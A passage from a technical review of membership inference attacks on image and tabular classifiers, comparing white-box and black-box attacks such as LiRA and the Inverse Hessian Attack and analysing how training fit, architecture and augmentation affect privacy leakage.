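Across these five networks, a complete fit to the training data predicts leakage beyond the gap attack better than parameter count does. The Purchase100 network is the smallest of the five, yet its extra leakage is close to the DenseNet's, and both fit their training sets completely. The Texas100 network is more than five times the size of the Purchase100 network, but it fits its training set much less well and has far less extra leakage. AlexNet seems to be an exception, but with Rezaei and Liu's training accuracy of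 92.5% its difference becomes +0.8 points, which would fit the pattern. The evidence is only suggestive, because the networks were trained on three different datasets and capacity could still matter indirectly, as a wider or deeper network may reach a complete fit more easily.

In Rezaei and Liu's CIFAR-10 measurements, both architectures fit their training data almost completely. The ResNet had a training accuracy of 99.4% and a gap of 5.5 points, and the DenseNet had 100% and 4.5 points. The confidence attack scored 54.1% on the ResNet and 56.1% on the DenseNet. On correctly classified records, the gradient attack scored 52.8% and 54.9%, respectively. The DenseNet again leaks more with a smaller gap, but only by about 2 points, and the reported spreads are about as large as that difference. The smaller difference is consistent with training fit explaining much of the CIFAR-100 result, although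 CIFAR-10 is also an easier task on which both networks leak little.

A better test of capacity would keep the design and training recipe fixed and change only the number of parameters, as later experiments on other models do. Nasr and colleagues could have come closer to this by also attacking a smaller DenseNet from bearpaw's collection, which has 0.77 million parameters and 77.1% test accuracy on CIFAR-100. Comparing the two DenseNets would at least have kept the pattern of connections the same.

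## Whether access to the weights reveals more than the loss

Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack was 6.6 points more accurate than their black-box attack on the DenseNet and 2.1 points more accurate on the ResNet. If weights reveal this much more than outputs, then comparing architectures by their outputs alone misses part of the leakage, and a larger part in some architectures than in others. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) proved that, under one assumption about training, the best attack needs only the loss, so the weights add nothing. Nobody disputes the proof, but developers do not usually train networks in the way it assumes.

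### When the loss is enough

Training a network twice on the same records gives different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random. Sablayrolles and colleagues model this randomness with a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of ending up with weights θ is proportional to

exp(−(total training loss of θ) / T).

The temperature T controls how random training is. When T is near zero, training almost always finds weights with the lowest possible loss. A higher T makes weights with higher loss more likely.

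The best attack then follows from Bayes' rule. Write ℓ(θ, z) for the loss of weights θ on record z.

1. Fix the other training records, and let p(θ) be the probability of weights θ when the developer trains on those records alone.
2. Adding z to the training set raises the total loss by ℓ(θ, z), which multiplies the probability of θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T).
3. Probabilities must still add up to one, so divide by the average of exp(−ℓ(t, z)/T) over models t drawn from p.
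4. The probability of θ with the record, divided by its probability without the record, is therefore exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) divided by that average. Everything else about the weights cancels.

If τ(z) is the number for which the average equals exp(−τ(z)/T), the logarithm of this ratio is

s = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T.

When members and non-members are equally common, the probability that z is a member is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It exceeds one half exactly when the target's loss is below τ(z).

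The threshold τ(z) measures how hard each record z is. It is a kind of average, weighted towards low values, of the losses on z of models trained without it. Suppose T is 1 and the target model has a loss of 0.1 on each of two photographs. If τ is also 0.1 for the first, most models would do as well on it, and the probability of membership stays at 50%. If τ is 3 for the second, the same loss raises the probability to 95%.

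An attacker who does not know the other training records has to average over what they might be. The weights affect this average only through their losses on other records, which a black-box attacker can also query. A penalty on large weights does not change the result, because it is the same whether or not z is in the training set and cancels in step 4.

### The same rule for different architectures

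Under the theorem, black-box and white-box attackers do equally well against any given model, but some models can still leak more than others. The attack's success depends on how far ℓ(θ, z) falls below τ(z) for members compared with non-members, and two architectures with the same generalisation gap can have very different losses. For instance, the DenseNet's losses on members were much lower than the ResNet's. A difference in leakage between architectures is therefore not evidence against the theorem.

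Sablayrolles and colleagues also attacked two architectures with similar generalisation gaps. They trained a ResNet-101 and a VGG16, an older convolutional network with about three times as many parameters, on half of ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their attack classified a record as a member if its loss was below a threshold, which was the same for every record. They repeated the experiment with two strengths of data augmentation.

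| Augmentation | ResNet-101, gap attack | ResNet-101, loss threshold | VGG16, gap attack | VGG16, loss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 90.8% |
| Flips and small crops | 69.5% | 77.4% | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| Flips and larger crops | 65.4% | 68.0% | 63.8% | 64.3% |

The gap attack's accuracy implies generalisation gaps of 52.6 and 54.8 points without augmentation. At these nearly equal gaps, the two networks leak almost the same amount despite the large difference in size. Augmentation has a much greater effect, reducing the loss attack's lead over the gap attack from 14.1 points to 2.6 on the ResNet-101 and from 13.4 to 0.5 on the VGG16. These are average accuracies with one threshold for all records, so they could hide a difference in how exposed the most vulnerable records are.

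Estimating a separate threshold for each record barely improved average accuracy. On a small convolutional network trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gap attack scored 69.4%, a single loss threshold 77.1%, and separate thresholds estimated from 30 shadow models 77.6%. Sablayrolles and colleagues found that most of the estimated thresholds were close to one central value. LiRA gains most at low false-positive rates, which average accuracy does not measure.

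The same paper includes an attack that uses the weights, and it beat the single loss threshold. The attacker trains a reference model with weights θ₀ on separate data, then computes

−(θ − θ₀) · ∇ℓ(θ₀, z),

which is large when the target's weights differ from the reference weights in the direction that a training step on z would have moved them. On logistic regressions that separate trucks from boats, the weight-based attack scored 57.0% against 54.4% for the loss threshold with 400 images, and 51.8% against 51.0% with 6,000.

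To first order, the formula equals ℓ(θ₀, z) − ℓ(θ, z), the reference model's loss minus the target's, which a black-box attacker with a reference model can compute directly. The weight-based attack adjusts for each record's difficulty and the single threshold does not, so calibration alone, rather than access to the weights, could explain the gain. Sablayrolles and colleagues did not test per-record black-box thresholds on these regressions.

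### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two networks can give the same answer using different features of a record. *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) shows this with a face-recognition network whose training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a distinctive pink background. The background influenced the network's answer most on that photograph, whereas Blair's face had the most influence on test photographs of him.

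They argue that such idiosyncratic features are evidence of membership even when the network's outputs look normal. Suppose 10% of all celebrity photographs show sunglasses, but 30% of one celebrity's training photographs do. The network may learn to treat sunglasses as a sign of that person. An attacker who finds this in the weights, and knows that sunglasses don't generally indicate identity, has some evidence that a picture of the person in sunglasses was a member. Another network could produce the same probabilities from other features, and a black-box attacker could not tell the two networks apart. Under the Boltzmann assumption, it would not matter which features the network used once the attacker knew the loss and the right threshold.

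Leino and Fredrikson derive the best attack on linear models, assuming that features are independent and normally distributed within each class, with the same variance in the training set as in the population. The attack's weight for each feature is the feature's average in the training set minus its average in the population, all divided by its variance. The attacker knows neither average, but can train a proxy model on other data from the same population. Subtracting the proxy's weights from the target's gives approximately the right attack weights.

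In a deep network, the attacker keeps the target's lower layers, trains new upper layers on other data, and replaces both the original and the new upper layers with linear approximations around the record. The attacker repeats this at each layer, and a small network combines the results. A second version learns how to compare the weights of the two approximations instead of subtracting them.

Leino and Fredrikson tested both versions on nine real data sets. The next table covers the four with the smallest gaps and the two CIFAR sets. The gaps are calculated from the reported accuracies.

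| Data set | Gap (points) | Gap attack | Black-box, shadow models | White-box, subtraction | White-box, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.1 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Adult (census records) | 1.2 | 50.6% | 52.4% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Pima Diabetes | 3.3 | 51.7% | 50.8% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 4.3 | 52.2% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.2 | 66.6% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 70.9% |
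| CIFAR-100 | 66.5 | 83.1% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 87.2% |

On MNIST, with a gap of only 1.1 points, the subtraction attack had an advantage of 0.15, more than twelve times the gap attack's 0.012. White-box access gave little or no gain on the other three models with small gaps, and on Adult the black-box attack did best.

Leino and Fredrikson care more about precision than accuracy, so they raised the threshold until only the top-scoring 10% or 1% of a sample of known non-members would pass. The learned attack reached at least 75% precision on MNIST, and the subtraction attack more than 70% on Breast Cancer Wisconsin. At 75% precision, three in four accusations are correct, which is serious but far from certain. The breast cancer figure is also uncertain, because each model had only about 142 training records and a strict threshold flags just a few of them.

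On synthetic data, a linear model with 100% training and test accuracy still leaked membership information. The subtraction attack scored 60.5% with 100 training records and 55.0% with 400. But the model's confidence may have differed between members and non-members, so the result does not show that the attacker needed the weights.

The subtraction attack is closer to a black-box attack than its description suggests. The difference in weights times the record's features, plus the difference in constants, equals the target's raw score for the correct class minus the proxy's. The linear approximations used for deep networks preserve this equality at the record. Part of the attack's success could therefore come from comparing the target with a reference model, which the shadow-model baseline did not do for individual records. Access to the weights still lets the attacker build proxies that share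 the target's lower layers, which a black-box attacker cannot do.

### Neurons in different places

Sharing layers avoids a neuron-ordering problem that hampers many white-box attacks. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Neuron 12 in a shadow model may therefore detect the same feature as neuron 47 in the target, and an attack that learns to rely on neuron 12 will fail on the target. The output layer does not have this problem, because each output always represents the same class.

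Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, measured how much misalignment weakened an attack on a small CIFAR-10 network. The attack used the activations of the second-to-last layer. Its AUC was 0.805 when it was trained on the target's own members and non-members, but only 0.509, barely above chance, when it was trained on ten shadow models. The activations therefore contained plenty of information about membership, but the attack trained on shadow models could barely use it.

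Different starting weights were the main reason the shadow models' weights differed from the target's. In the first layer, the distance between the target's weights and a shadow model's was 12.09 when only the starting weights differed, about the same as after randomly shuffling the target's filters (11.81). The distance was only 3.42 with a different batch order and 5.11 with entirely different training records. An attacker who knows the starting weights can thus train much better shadow models. Attackers can often know them when a developer fine-tunes a public model.

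Other attackers can reorder each shadow model's neurons to match the target's. Cretu and colleagues found that reordering strongly improved attacks on activations but helped gradient attacks only sometimes. For white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, it raised the true-positive rate by 4.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. In their tests, a last-layer version of Leino and Fredrikson's attack did worse than an ordinary shadow-model attack on the same features.

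Weak white-box results may therefore be due as much to badly matched shadow models as to a lack of information in the weights. Misalignment may also partly explain why the gradient attack of Nasr and colleagues did so much worse on the DenseNet when it learned from a shadow model. Cretu and colleagues add that the black-box theorem conflicts with experiments in which white-box attacks beat black-box attacks by double-digit margins. But such experiments cannot refute a theorem about the best possible attacks, because their black-box attacks may have been far from the best.

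### How SGD spreads the weights

A more direct challenge is that the Boltzmann assumption suits a special algorithm, which adds carefully chosen random noise at each step and gradually shrinks its steps towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes substantial steps, and its randomness comes from the choice of batches. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) derive the best attack for SGD and find that it needs access to the weights.

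A long, narrow valley illustrates the difference, with height as the training loss and position as the weights. Under a Boltzmann distribution, probability depends only on height, so trained models spread far along the valley floor but hardly at all up its steep sides. In SGD, the noise from the batches is stronger in the steep directions. For small learning rates, this roughly cancels the effect of the steepness, and the models spread about equally in all directions. The probability of a set of weights then depends on its distance from the lowest point, which can differ between two sets with the same loss.

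To measure that distance, the attacker needs the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how steep the valley is in each direction. Near the bottom, the gradient is H times the displacement from the minimum, so multiplying the gradient by the inverse matrix H⁻¹ recovers the displacement. Without a penalty on large weights, the log-likelihood ratio for a record is

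S(1 − μ) / (2nL\*) × [ℓ/(1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂)/η],

with

I₁ = ‖H⁻¹g‖² / n and I₂ = 2 (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g).

Here ℓ is the loss on the record, g is its gradient, and G is the sum of the gradients of the other training records divided by n, the size of the training set. S is the batch size, η the learning rate, μ the momentum (how much of each step carries over to the next) and L\* the training loss at the minimum. A weight penalty adds two more terms, which made almost no difference in the experiments.

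The formula in effect tests whether the record's gradient cancels the sum of the other training records' gradients, which the attacker knows. When the weights are exactly at the minimum, the gradients of all the training records sum to zero. If the record is a member, the others must therefore sum to the opposite of its own gradient, so G = −g/n. I₂ is then −2‖H⁻¹g‖²/n, which outweighs I₁ and makes the score positive. If the record is not a member, the other gradients sum to zero without it, so G is zero and I₁ lowers the score.

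The derivation assumes that the loss is approximately quadratic around the minimum and that SGD has reached a stationary state, in which the weights keep fluctuating but their average and spread no longer change. It also assumes that removing one record changes neither the Hessian nor the loss at the minimum. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold for large training sets unless the record is an outlier, but outliers are often the records most at risk. The formula for the noise also requires individual losses to be close to the average and the loss at the minimum to be nonzero.

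Even if all of this holds, the theorem shows only that the best attacker uses the weights, because the formula contains them. It doesn't show how much accuracy an attacker loses by using only the model's outputs, which Suri and colleagues say remains unclear.

### Networks that fit their data exactly

The non-zero loss requirement matters for comparing architectures because the networks that leaked most beyond the gap attack in the previous section had 100% training accuracy. If every training record has zero loss, every batch gradient at the minimum is zero and SGD stops fluctuating. The distribution of weights around the minimum then shrinks to a single point, and the formula divides by zero. With the usual logarithmic loss, a classifier can approach zero loss but never reach it, so its weights may keep growing without settling into a stationary state. A weight penalty, which Suri and colleagues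 used, prevents this by keeping the loss above zero.

In a large network, H also usually has no inverse, because the weights can change in many directions without affecting the training loss. An attacker can ignore those directions or add a small constant to the curvature, but the result is an approximation whose quality depends on the network.

The gradient-balancing signal also weakens as the fit improves. If every member has almost no loss, each also has almost no gradient, so removing one leaves almost no gap. Their very small loss still distinguishes members from many non-members, but a black-box attacker can observe that too.

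In the Boltzmann model, as T goes to zero, training picks uniformly at random among the weights that fit every training record exactly. If the target also fits z exactly, the likelihood ratio becomes one divided by the share of models trained without z that also fit z exactly. If that share is one in twenty, the odds of membership rise twentyfold. Two architectures that fit their training data equally well can therefore leak different amounts if one is less likely to fit new records exactly. This is an idealisation, because real SGD does not choose evenly among perfect fits.

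A separate theory concerns the solution that gradient descent tends towards once it has fitted the data. At such a solution, the weights satisfy the KKT conditions, which are optimality conditions that tie them to the training records. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, under further conditions, the outputs of certain shallow networks are at least as large as a fixed margin on every training record and, when the data are high-dimensional, far smaller on new records. The output alone then separates members from non-members, and this guarantee still holds under small deviations from the exact solution. *ImpMIA* uses the same conditions for a white-box attack on larger networks, which looks for the candidate records whose gradients best reconstruct the trained weights and needs no shadow models. Exact fitting can therefore give a strong signal to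 attackers with or without access to the weights, and the SGD theorem does not settle which signal is stronger.

### An attack that needs the rest of the training set

Suri and colleagues turned their formula into the Inverse Hessian Attack. Computing H⁻¹ takes so much computation that they mostly tested very small models. For Purchase-100, the shopping data, they trained networks with 32 hidden neurons (about 22,500 parameters) on 80,000 records and reached 90% test accuracy. For FashionMNIST, a set of clothing photographs, the networks had six hidden neurons. The third task was to tell odd from even MNIST digits with a linear model. They trained 128 models per task, each on a random half of the data. When LiRA attacked one model, it used the other 127 as reference models. The percentages in the table are TPR at 0.1% FPR.

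| Attack | Purchase-100 | MNIST, odd or even | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | AUC 0.531, 0.00% | AUC 0.500, 0.09% | AUC 0.507, 0.10% |
| LiRA (black-box) | AUC 0.644, 0.98% | AUC 0.568, 0.63% | AUC 0.578, 0.63% |
| Inverse Hessian Attack | AUC 0.703, 7.52% | AUC 0.542, 0.51% | AUC 0.594, 0.89% |

On Purchase-100, the white-box attack identified more than seven times as many members as LiRA at the strict false-positive rate. It did only slightly better than LiRA on FashionMNIST and worse on MNIST. The MNIST result fits the theory poorly, because Suri and colleagues chose that model's squared-error loss to satisfy the quadratic assumption.

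The comparison is also uneven because the Inverse Hessian Attack requires knowledge of every training record except the one in question, and LiRA does not. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) lists both this knowledge and access to the weights as requirements of the attack. To find out whether this knowledge or access to the weights matters more, Suri and colleagues gave black-box attackers the same knowledge on a smaller Purchase-100 training set. For each of 1,000 target records, they trained 100 reference models on the target model's training set without that record. The best of these attacks had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the Inverse Hessian Attack.

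They conclude that most of the gain comes from the weights. The evidence points that way, but the black-box attacks in the test were clearly not the best possible. An optimal attacker cannot do worse with more knowledge, yet ordinary LiRA had an AUC of 0.767 and a version that used the extra knowledge had only 0.633. The attacks do seem to detect different things. At a false-positive rate of about 30%, LiRA agreed with the best black-box attack with the extra knowledge on 73% of members, but with the Inverse Hessian Attack on only 44%.

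Losing part of the training set quickly weakens the attack, as the results on the smaller data set show.

| Share of the other training records known | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.791 | 19.09% |
| 90% | 0.733 | 4.17% |
| 80% | 0.692 | 1.59% |
| 20% | 0.577 | 0.11% |
| *LiRA, for comparison* | *0.743* | *2.79%* |

The gradient-balancing argument explains the sharp fall. The gap left by one record is tiny, so the gradients of thousands of unknown records can easily hide it. A developer auditing its own model knows the whole training set, but an outside attacker almost never does.

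Computing time and memory also limit the attack. On the Purchase-100 network, Suri and colleagues needed 43 minutes to prepare the Hessian and 192 minutes to train LiRA's reference models, so the white-box audit of a small model is faster. But the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for the 25.6-million-parameter DenseNet it would take up about 2.6 petabytes at four bytes per entry. An approximate method avoids storing the matrix and gave nearly identical results on the small models, but it took 85 seconds per record, or almost a day for 1,000 records.

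The attack was less reliable on a network with four layers instead of two. The approximate version had an AUC of 0.691, against LiRA's 0.843, and a TPR of 0.16%, against 9.09%. Suri and colleagues then raised the constant they add to the Hessian's curvature from 0.2 to 0.5. AUC rose to 0.768 and TPR to 12.12%, so the white-box attack beat LiRA on TPR at the strict rate but still had a lower AUC. They do not yet know how to choose the constant before running an audit. This makes it risky to compare architectures with the attack, because an apparent difference in leakage could simply mean that the constant suited one network better.

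### Probing the activations

*LeakBoost* proposes a way to extract more from the weights without a Hessian or the rest of the training set. The attacker starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until its activations in the target model resemble those of the candidate record. The attacker then runs an existing gradient-based test, GLiR, on the new image instead of the candidate record. This is meant to amplify small differences between the network's internal responses to members and non-members.

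The results vary widely between architectures. The next table shows the results for CIFAR-10, again with gaps calculated from the reported accuracies. ViT-4 is a small vision Transformer, which uses attention in place of convolutions. The middle column shows the best of four other white-box attacks.

| Network | Gap (points) | Best other attack, AUC | LeakBoost, AUC | LeakBoost, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
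|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-4 | 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.811 | 2.39% |
| DenseNet | 8.9 | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.37% |
| ResNet-18 | 10.4 | 0.586 | 0.530 | 0.08% |
| AlexNet | 14.0 | 0.578 | 0.885 | 3.05% |

The ViT-4 is the safest of the four under the older attacks, as its small gap would suggest, but the second leakiest under LeakBoost. On CIFAR-100 it again has the smallest gap, 22 points, but the highest LeakBoost AUC, 0.838. If these figures hold up, they are strong evidence that architectures can differ in leakage in ways that neither the gap nor ordinary attacks detect. They would also be an exception to the previous section's pattern of extra leakage accompanying a complete fit, since the ViT-4 classified only 72% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly.

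The LeakBoost results call for caution, partly because the paper compares the attack only with other white-box attacks. It is therefore unknown whether LiRA would find the same leakage from outputs alone. Some of the baselines are also weak, such as a Hessian-based attack that uses a single approximation step. The attacker tunes LeakBoost separately for each target on 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, although the stated threat model gives the attacker no training records. On the ViT-4, the signal almost disappears when the attack runs 200 adjustment steps instead of 80.

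LeakBoost is not a reliable measure of leakage for every architecture either. The gap attack's AUC equals its accuracy, which is 0.552 for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.638 for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100. LeakBoost scored lower, at 0.530 and 0.591. Its low AUCs are therefore weak evidence of how much these networks leak.

### How much of the white-box advantage survives calibration

The prevailing view in 2026 is still that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box attacks, which bring marginal gains at best. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) both state this view, but rely on earlier work to support it. The second cites the theorem of Sablayrolles and colleagues, so its support is only as strong as the Boltzmann assumption.

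Direct comparisons provide better support. Suri and colleagues found that an older white-box attack, which measures a record's influence on its own loss, did no better than a plain loss threshold. Both had an AUC of 0.531 on Purchase-100, well below LiRA's 0.644.

On the public DenseNet, Song and Mittal's class-by-class confidence thresholds came within 0.6 points of the gradient attack of Nasr and colleagues, a difference about the size of the sampling error. Most of the gradient attack's original 6.6-point advantage therefore seems to come from a weak black-box baseline. Rezaei and Liu's result is harder to explain this way, since their gradient attack led by about 9 points among the DenseNet's correctly classified records. However, they did not test an attack calibrated for each record.

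None of this removes the difference between the two architectures, because the DenseNet also leaked more than the ResNet through its outputs. But it does weaken the claim that an attacker can learn much more from a large network's weights than from its outputs. The clearest white-box gain over a calibrated attack was on a network with about 22,500 parameters, where the attacker knew all but one of the training records.

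## Likelihood-ratio attacks on models with identical gaps

The comparisons so far mostly measured an attack's average success across records. Carlini and colleagues instead counted the members an attacker can identify with almost no false alarms, and found that leakage could differ by a factor of 100 between CIFAR-10 networks with identical generalisation gaps. Later experiments suggest that training choices can produce much of this spread within a single architecture. Architecture seems to matter too, but in the most closely matched comparison available here it changes leakage by a factor of about 1.5.

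### How LiRA works

LiRA tests whether the target model's confidence on a record is more typical of models trained on that record or of models trained without it.

1. **Shadow models.** The attacker trains many shadow models, each on a random half of a large data set. Every record is then in the training sets of about half the models (its "in" models) and missing from the rest (its "out" models), so one collection of models serves for all records. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for CIFAR-10.
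2. **Logits.** For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p of the record's correct class and computes its logit, log(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but their logits roughly follow a bell curve.
3. **Two Gaussians.** The attacker computes the mean and variance of the logits for the in models, and separately for the out models. These four numbers define two normal distributions.
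4. **Likelihood ratio.** The attacker queries the target, computes its logit on the record, and divides the density of the "in" distribution at that value by the density of the "out" distribution.
5. **Threshold.** The attacker calls the record a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which determines the false-positive rate.

Suppose the target model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 on each of two photographs, which is a logit of 3.9. For the first photograph, which is easy, the in models have a mean logit of 4 and the out models 3.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.07. For the second, which is hard, the in models have the same mean and standard deviation, but the out models have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the ratio is about 300.

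By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood-ratio test between two known distributions finds the most members possible at a given false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces the whole model to its confidence on one record and assumes that the logits are normal. On CIFAR-10, a single loss threshold has a TPR of 0.0% at 0.1% FPR. Setting a separate threshold for each record raises this to 1.7%. Adding logits then raises it to 1.9%, fitted Gaussians to 5.6%, and extra queries on flipped and shifted copies of the image to 8.4%. An offline version, which needs less compute because it trains only models that exclude the record, checks whether the target is unusually confident and reaches 7.1%.

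### Leakage concentrated in a few records

In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018), Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues had already tried attacking only unusual records. Carlini and colleagues compared a later attack by the same group with LiRA and several others. True-positive rates are given at a 0.1% false-positive rate throughout.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, TPR | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, TPR |
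|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow-model classifier (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Class-by-class thresholds (Song and Mittal) | 59.5% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 1.4% |
| Record-by-record thresholds (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| Outliers only (Long and colleagues) | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
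| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The outlier attack has the lowest accuracy of the six attacks but the second-highest TPR on CIFAR-10, after LiRA, because accuracy barely reflects this kind of success.

The generalisation gap does not show how memorisation is distributed across records. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a memorisation score for each record, which is the probability that a model classifies the record correctly after training on it minus the probability when the record is left out. Averaged over the training set, this score is almost exactly the expected generalisation gap. A gap of 10 points could therefore mean that the model has completely memorised one record in ten, or that every record is 10 points more likely to be classified correctly. The first model exposes many more individuals than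 the second.

Li and colleagues compared the results of attacks on CIFAR-100 networks with memorisation scores from an earlier project that had trained 4,000 models. Older attacks, such as loss thresholds, were worse at identifying highly memorised records than other members, whereas LiRA did better on records with higher scores. Leakage measured with LiRA across various augmentation and adversarial-training methods correlated much more weakly with the generalisation gap than earlier studies had found.

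Long and colleagues showed that models can leak membership even when their generalisation gap is small. Their networks had training and test accuracies within about a percentage point of each other, so a gap attack would have been at most about 50.5% accurate. From 20,000 MNIST images, they selected 16 with few close neighbours, measuring closeness by the raw class scores of reference models. They then flagged an image as a member if the target's loss on it was unusually low compared with the losses of models that had not trained on it.

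The attack was tested on 100 target models, with each image used to train half of them. It found 74% of the memberships with 93% precision and a 5% false-positive rate. With a stricter cut-off, it found 24% of the memberships and produced no false positives in 800 trials. The shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues never exceeded 50% precision on the same images. The likelihood-ratio attack found only 5% of memberships in census records and 3% in breast cancer records.

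Training for a tenth as long left the MNIST gap at one percentage point (rounded) but cut the share of memberships the attack found from 74% to 6%. Long and colleagues also compared their convolutional network with a simpler, fully connected one trained on Google's cloud service. The simpler network had almost no gap, and the attack found only 4% of memberships. They attributed the difference to the convolutional network's complexity. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the 4% comes from a single image and the simpler network was much less accurate (90% against 98% on test data).

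### Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks

Carlini and colleagues used LiRA to compare CIFAR-10 networks. They trained plain convolutional networks and Wide ResNets, which have more filters per layer than standard residual networks, and varied the size, optimiser and data augmentation. Networks with larger generalisation gaps tended to leak more, but some with identical gaps differed 100-fold in TPR at 0.1% FPR. More accurate networks also leaked more.

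The 100-fold difference is strong evidence against using the generalisation gap to measure leakage at low false-positive rates. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of architecture, because size, network family, optimiser and augmentation all varied across the models compared, and Carlini and colleagues do not discuss which of these distinguished the models in the most extreme pairs.

They did change these factors separately in further experiments, though without matching the gaps:

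- **Size.** With the optimiser and augmentation fixed, larger networks leaked more in both families. The convolutional networks had 16, 32 or 64 filters, and the Wide ResNets had widths of 1, 2 or 10.
- **Optimiser.** Training the widest network with plain SGD, SGD with momentum or Adam made little difference.
- **Augmentation.** Stronger augmentation of the same network reduced leakage.

The size experiment is the paper's best evidence that parameter count matters. But a larger network may also fit its training data more closely, and without matched gaps or training losses the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of closer fit. Carlini and colleagues found that architecture had only a small effect on leakage among publicly available CIFAR-10 models trained by other people. For example, a ResNet-18 leaked somewhat more than a MobileNet-v2.

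The main results on different data sets also contradict the rule of thumb that a larger gap means more leakage. Networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both reached 100% training accuracy, with test accuracies of 90% and 65% respectively. The CIFAR-10 network was easier to attack at low false-positive rates, even though its gap was 10 points and the ImageNet network's was 35. Attack AUC was still higher for the ImageNet network.

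### A thousand ResNet-18s on one training set

In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) trained more than 1,000 ResNet-18s on the same 30,000 CIFAR-10 images, using different training methods, and attacked them with LiRA. The attack's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate varied up to 10-fold among models with equal generalisation gaps, and up to 100-fold among models with equal test accuracies. They concluded, contrary to Carlini and colleagues, that the gap predicts leakage better than test accuracy does. The loss gap predicted leakage about as well as the accuracy gap.

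The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Rahmani and colleagues also found that, among models with the same gap, the more accurate ones tended to leak more. If two models have the same gap, the one with higher test accuracy must also have higher training accuracy, by the same amount. So at equal gaps, models that fit their training data more closely tended to leak more, as they did among the networks of Nasr and colleagues.

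The next table shows the effect of augmentation. The gaps are calculated from the accuracies. "Learned policy" is AutoAugment, a set of image transformations that an algorithm chose for CIFAR-10.

| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.55% | 23.5 | 19.56% |
| Mirror | 98.75% | 72.59% | 26.2 | 4.52% |
| Cutout (blanking out a patch) | 99.2% | 76.49% | 22.7 | 9.95% |
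| Learned policy | 99.4% | 80.75% | 18.7 | 2.91% |
| Cutout + mirror | 98.9% | 81.43% | 17.5 | 4.61% |
| Crop | 95.75% | 84.26% | 11.5 | 0.73% |
| Crop + cutout | 96.81% | 85.29% | 11.5 | 0.63% |
| Crop + cutout + mirror | 95.35% | 84.16% | 11.2 | 0.54% |
| Crop + mirror | 92.93% | 82.43% | 10.5 | 0.33% |
| All techniques | 94.94% | 89.15% | 5.8 | 0.18% |

Using every technique cut TPR about 100-fold while raising test accuracy by more than 12 points, so greater accuracy doesn't have to mean more leakage. Ranking the networks by gap broadly matches ranking them by leakage, but the network trained with mirroring alone had the largest gap and less than a quarter of the leakage of the network without augmentation.

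Rahmani and colleagues also attacked one network at six points during its training.

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 | 0.10% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.3% | 17.7 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 72.3% | 21.3 | 4.60% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 24.2 | 8.31% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 75.7% | 24.1 | 14.63% |
| 6 (latest) | 100% | 76.8% | 23.2 | 18.28% |

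Their reading of this table, that a larger gap makes an attack easier, is correct only up to the fourth checkpoint. After that, the gap shrank by a point while TPR more than doubled. Architecture, data and training method stayed the same, so only further training can explain the increase.

The difference is even larger across the two tables. The network at checkpoint 2 has a gap of 17.7 points and a TPR of 0.16%, barely above the 0.1% expected from chance. The finished network with cutout and mirroring has a gap of 17.5 points and a TPR of 4.61%, which is 29 times as high. The difference within a single architecture can therefore exceed the 10-fold range.

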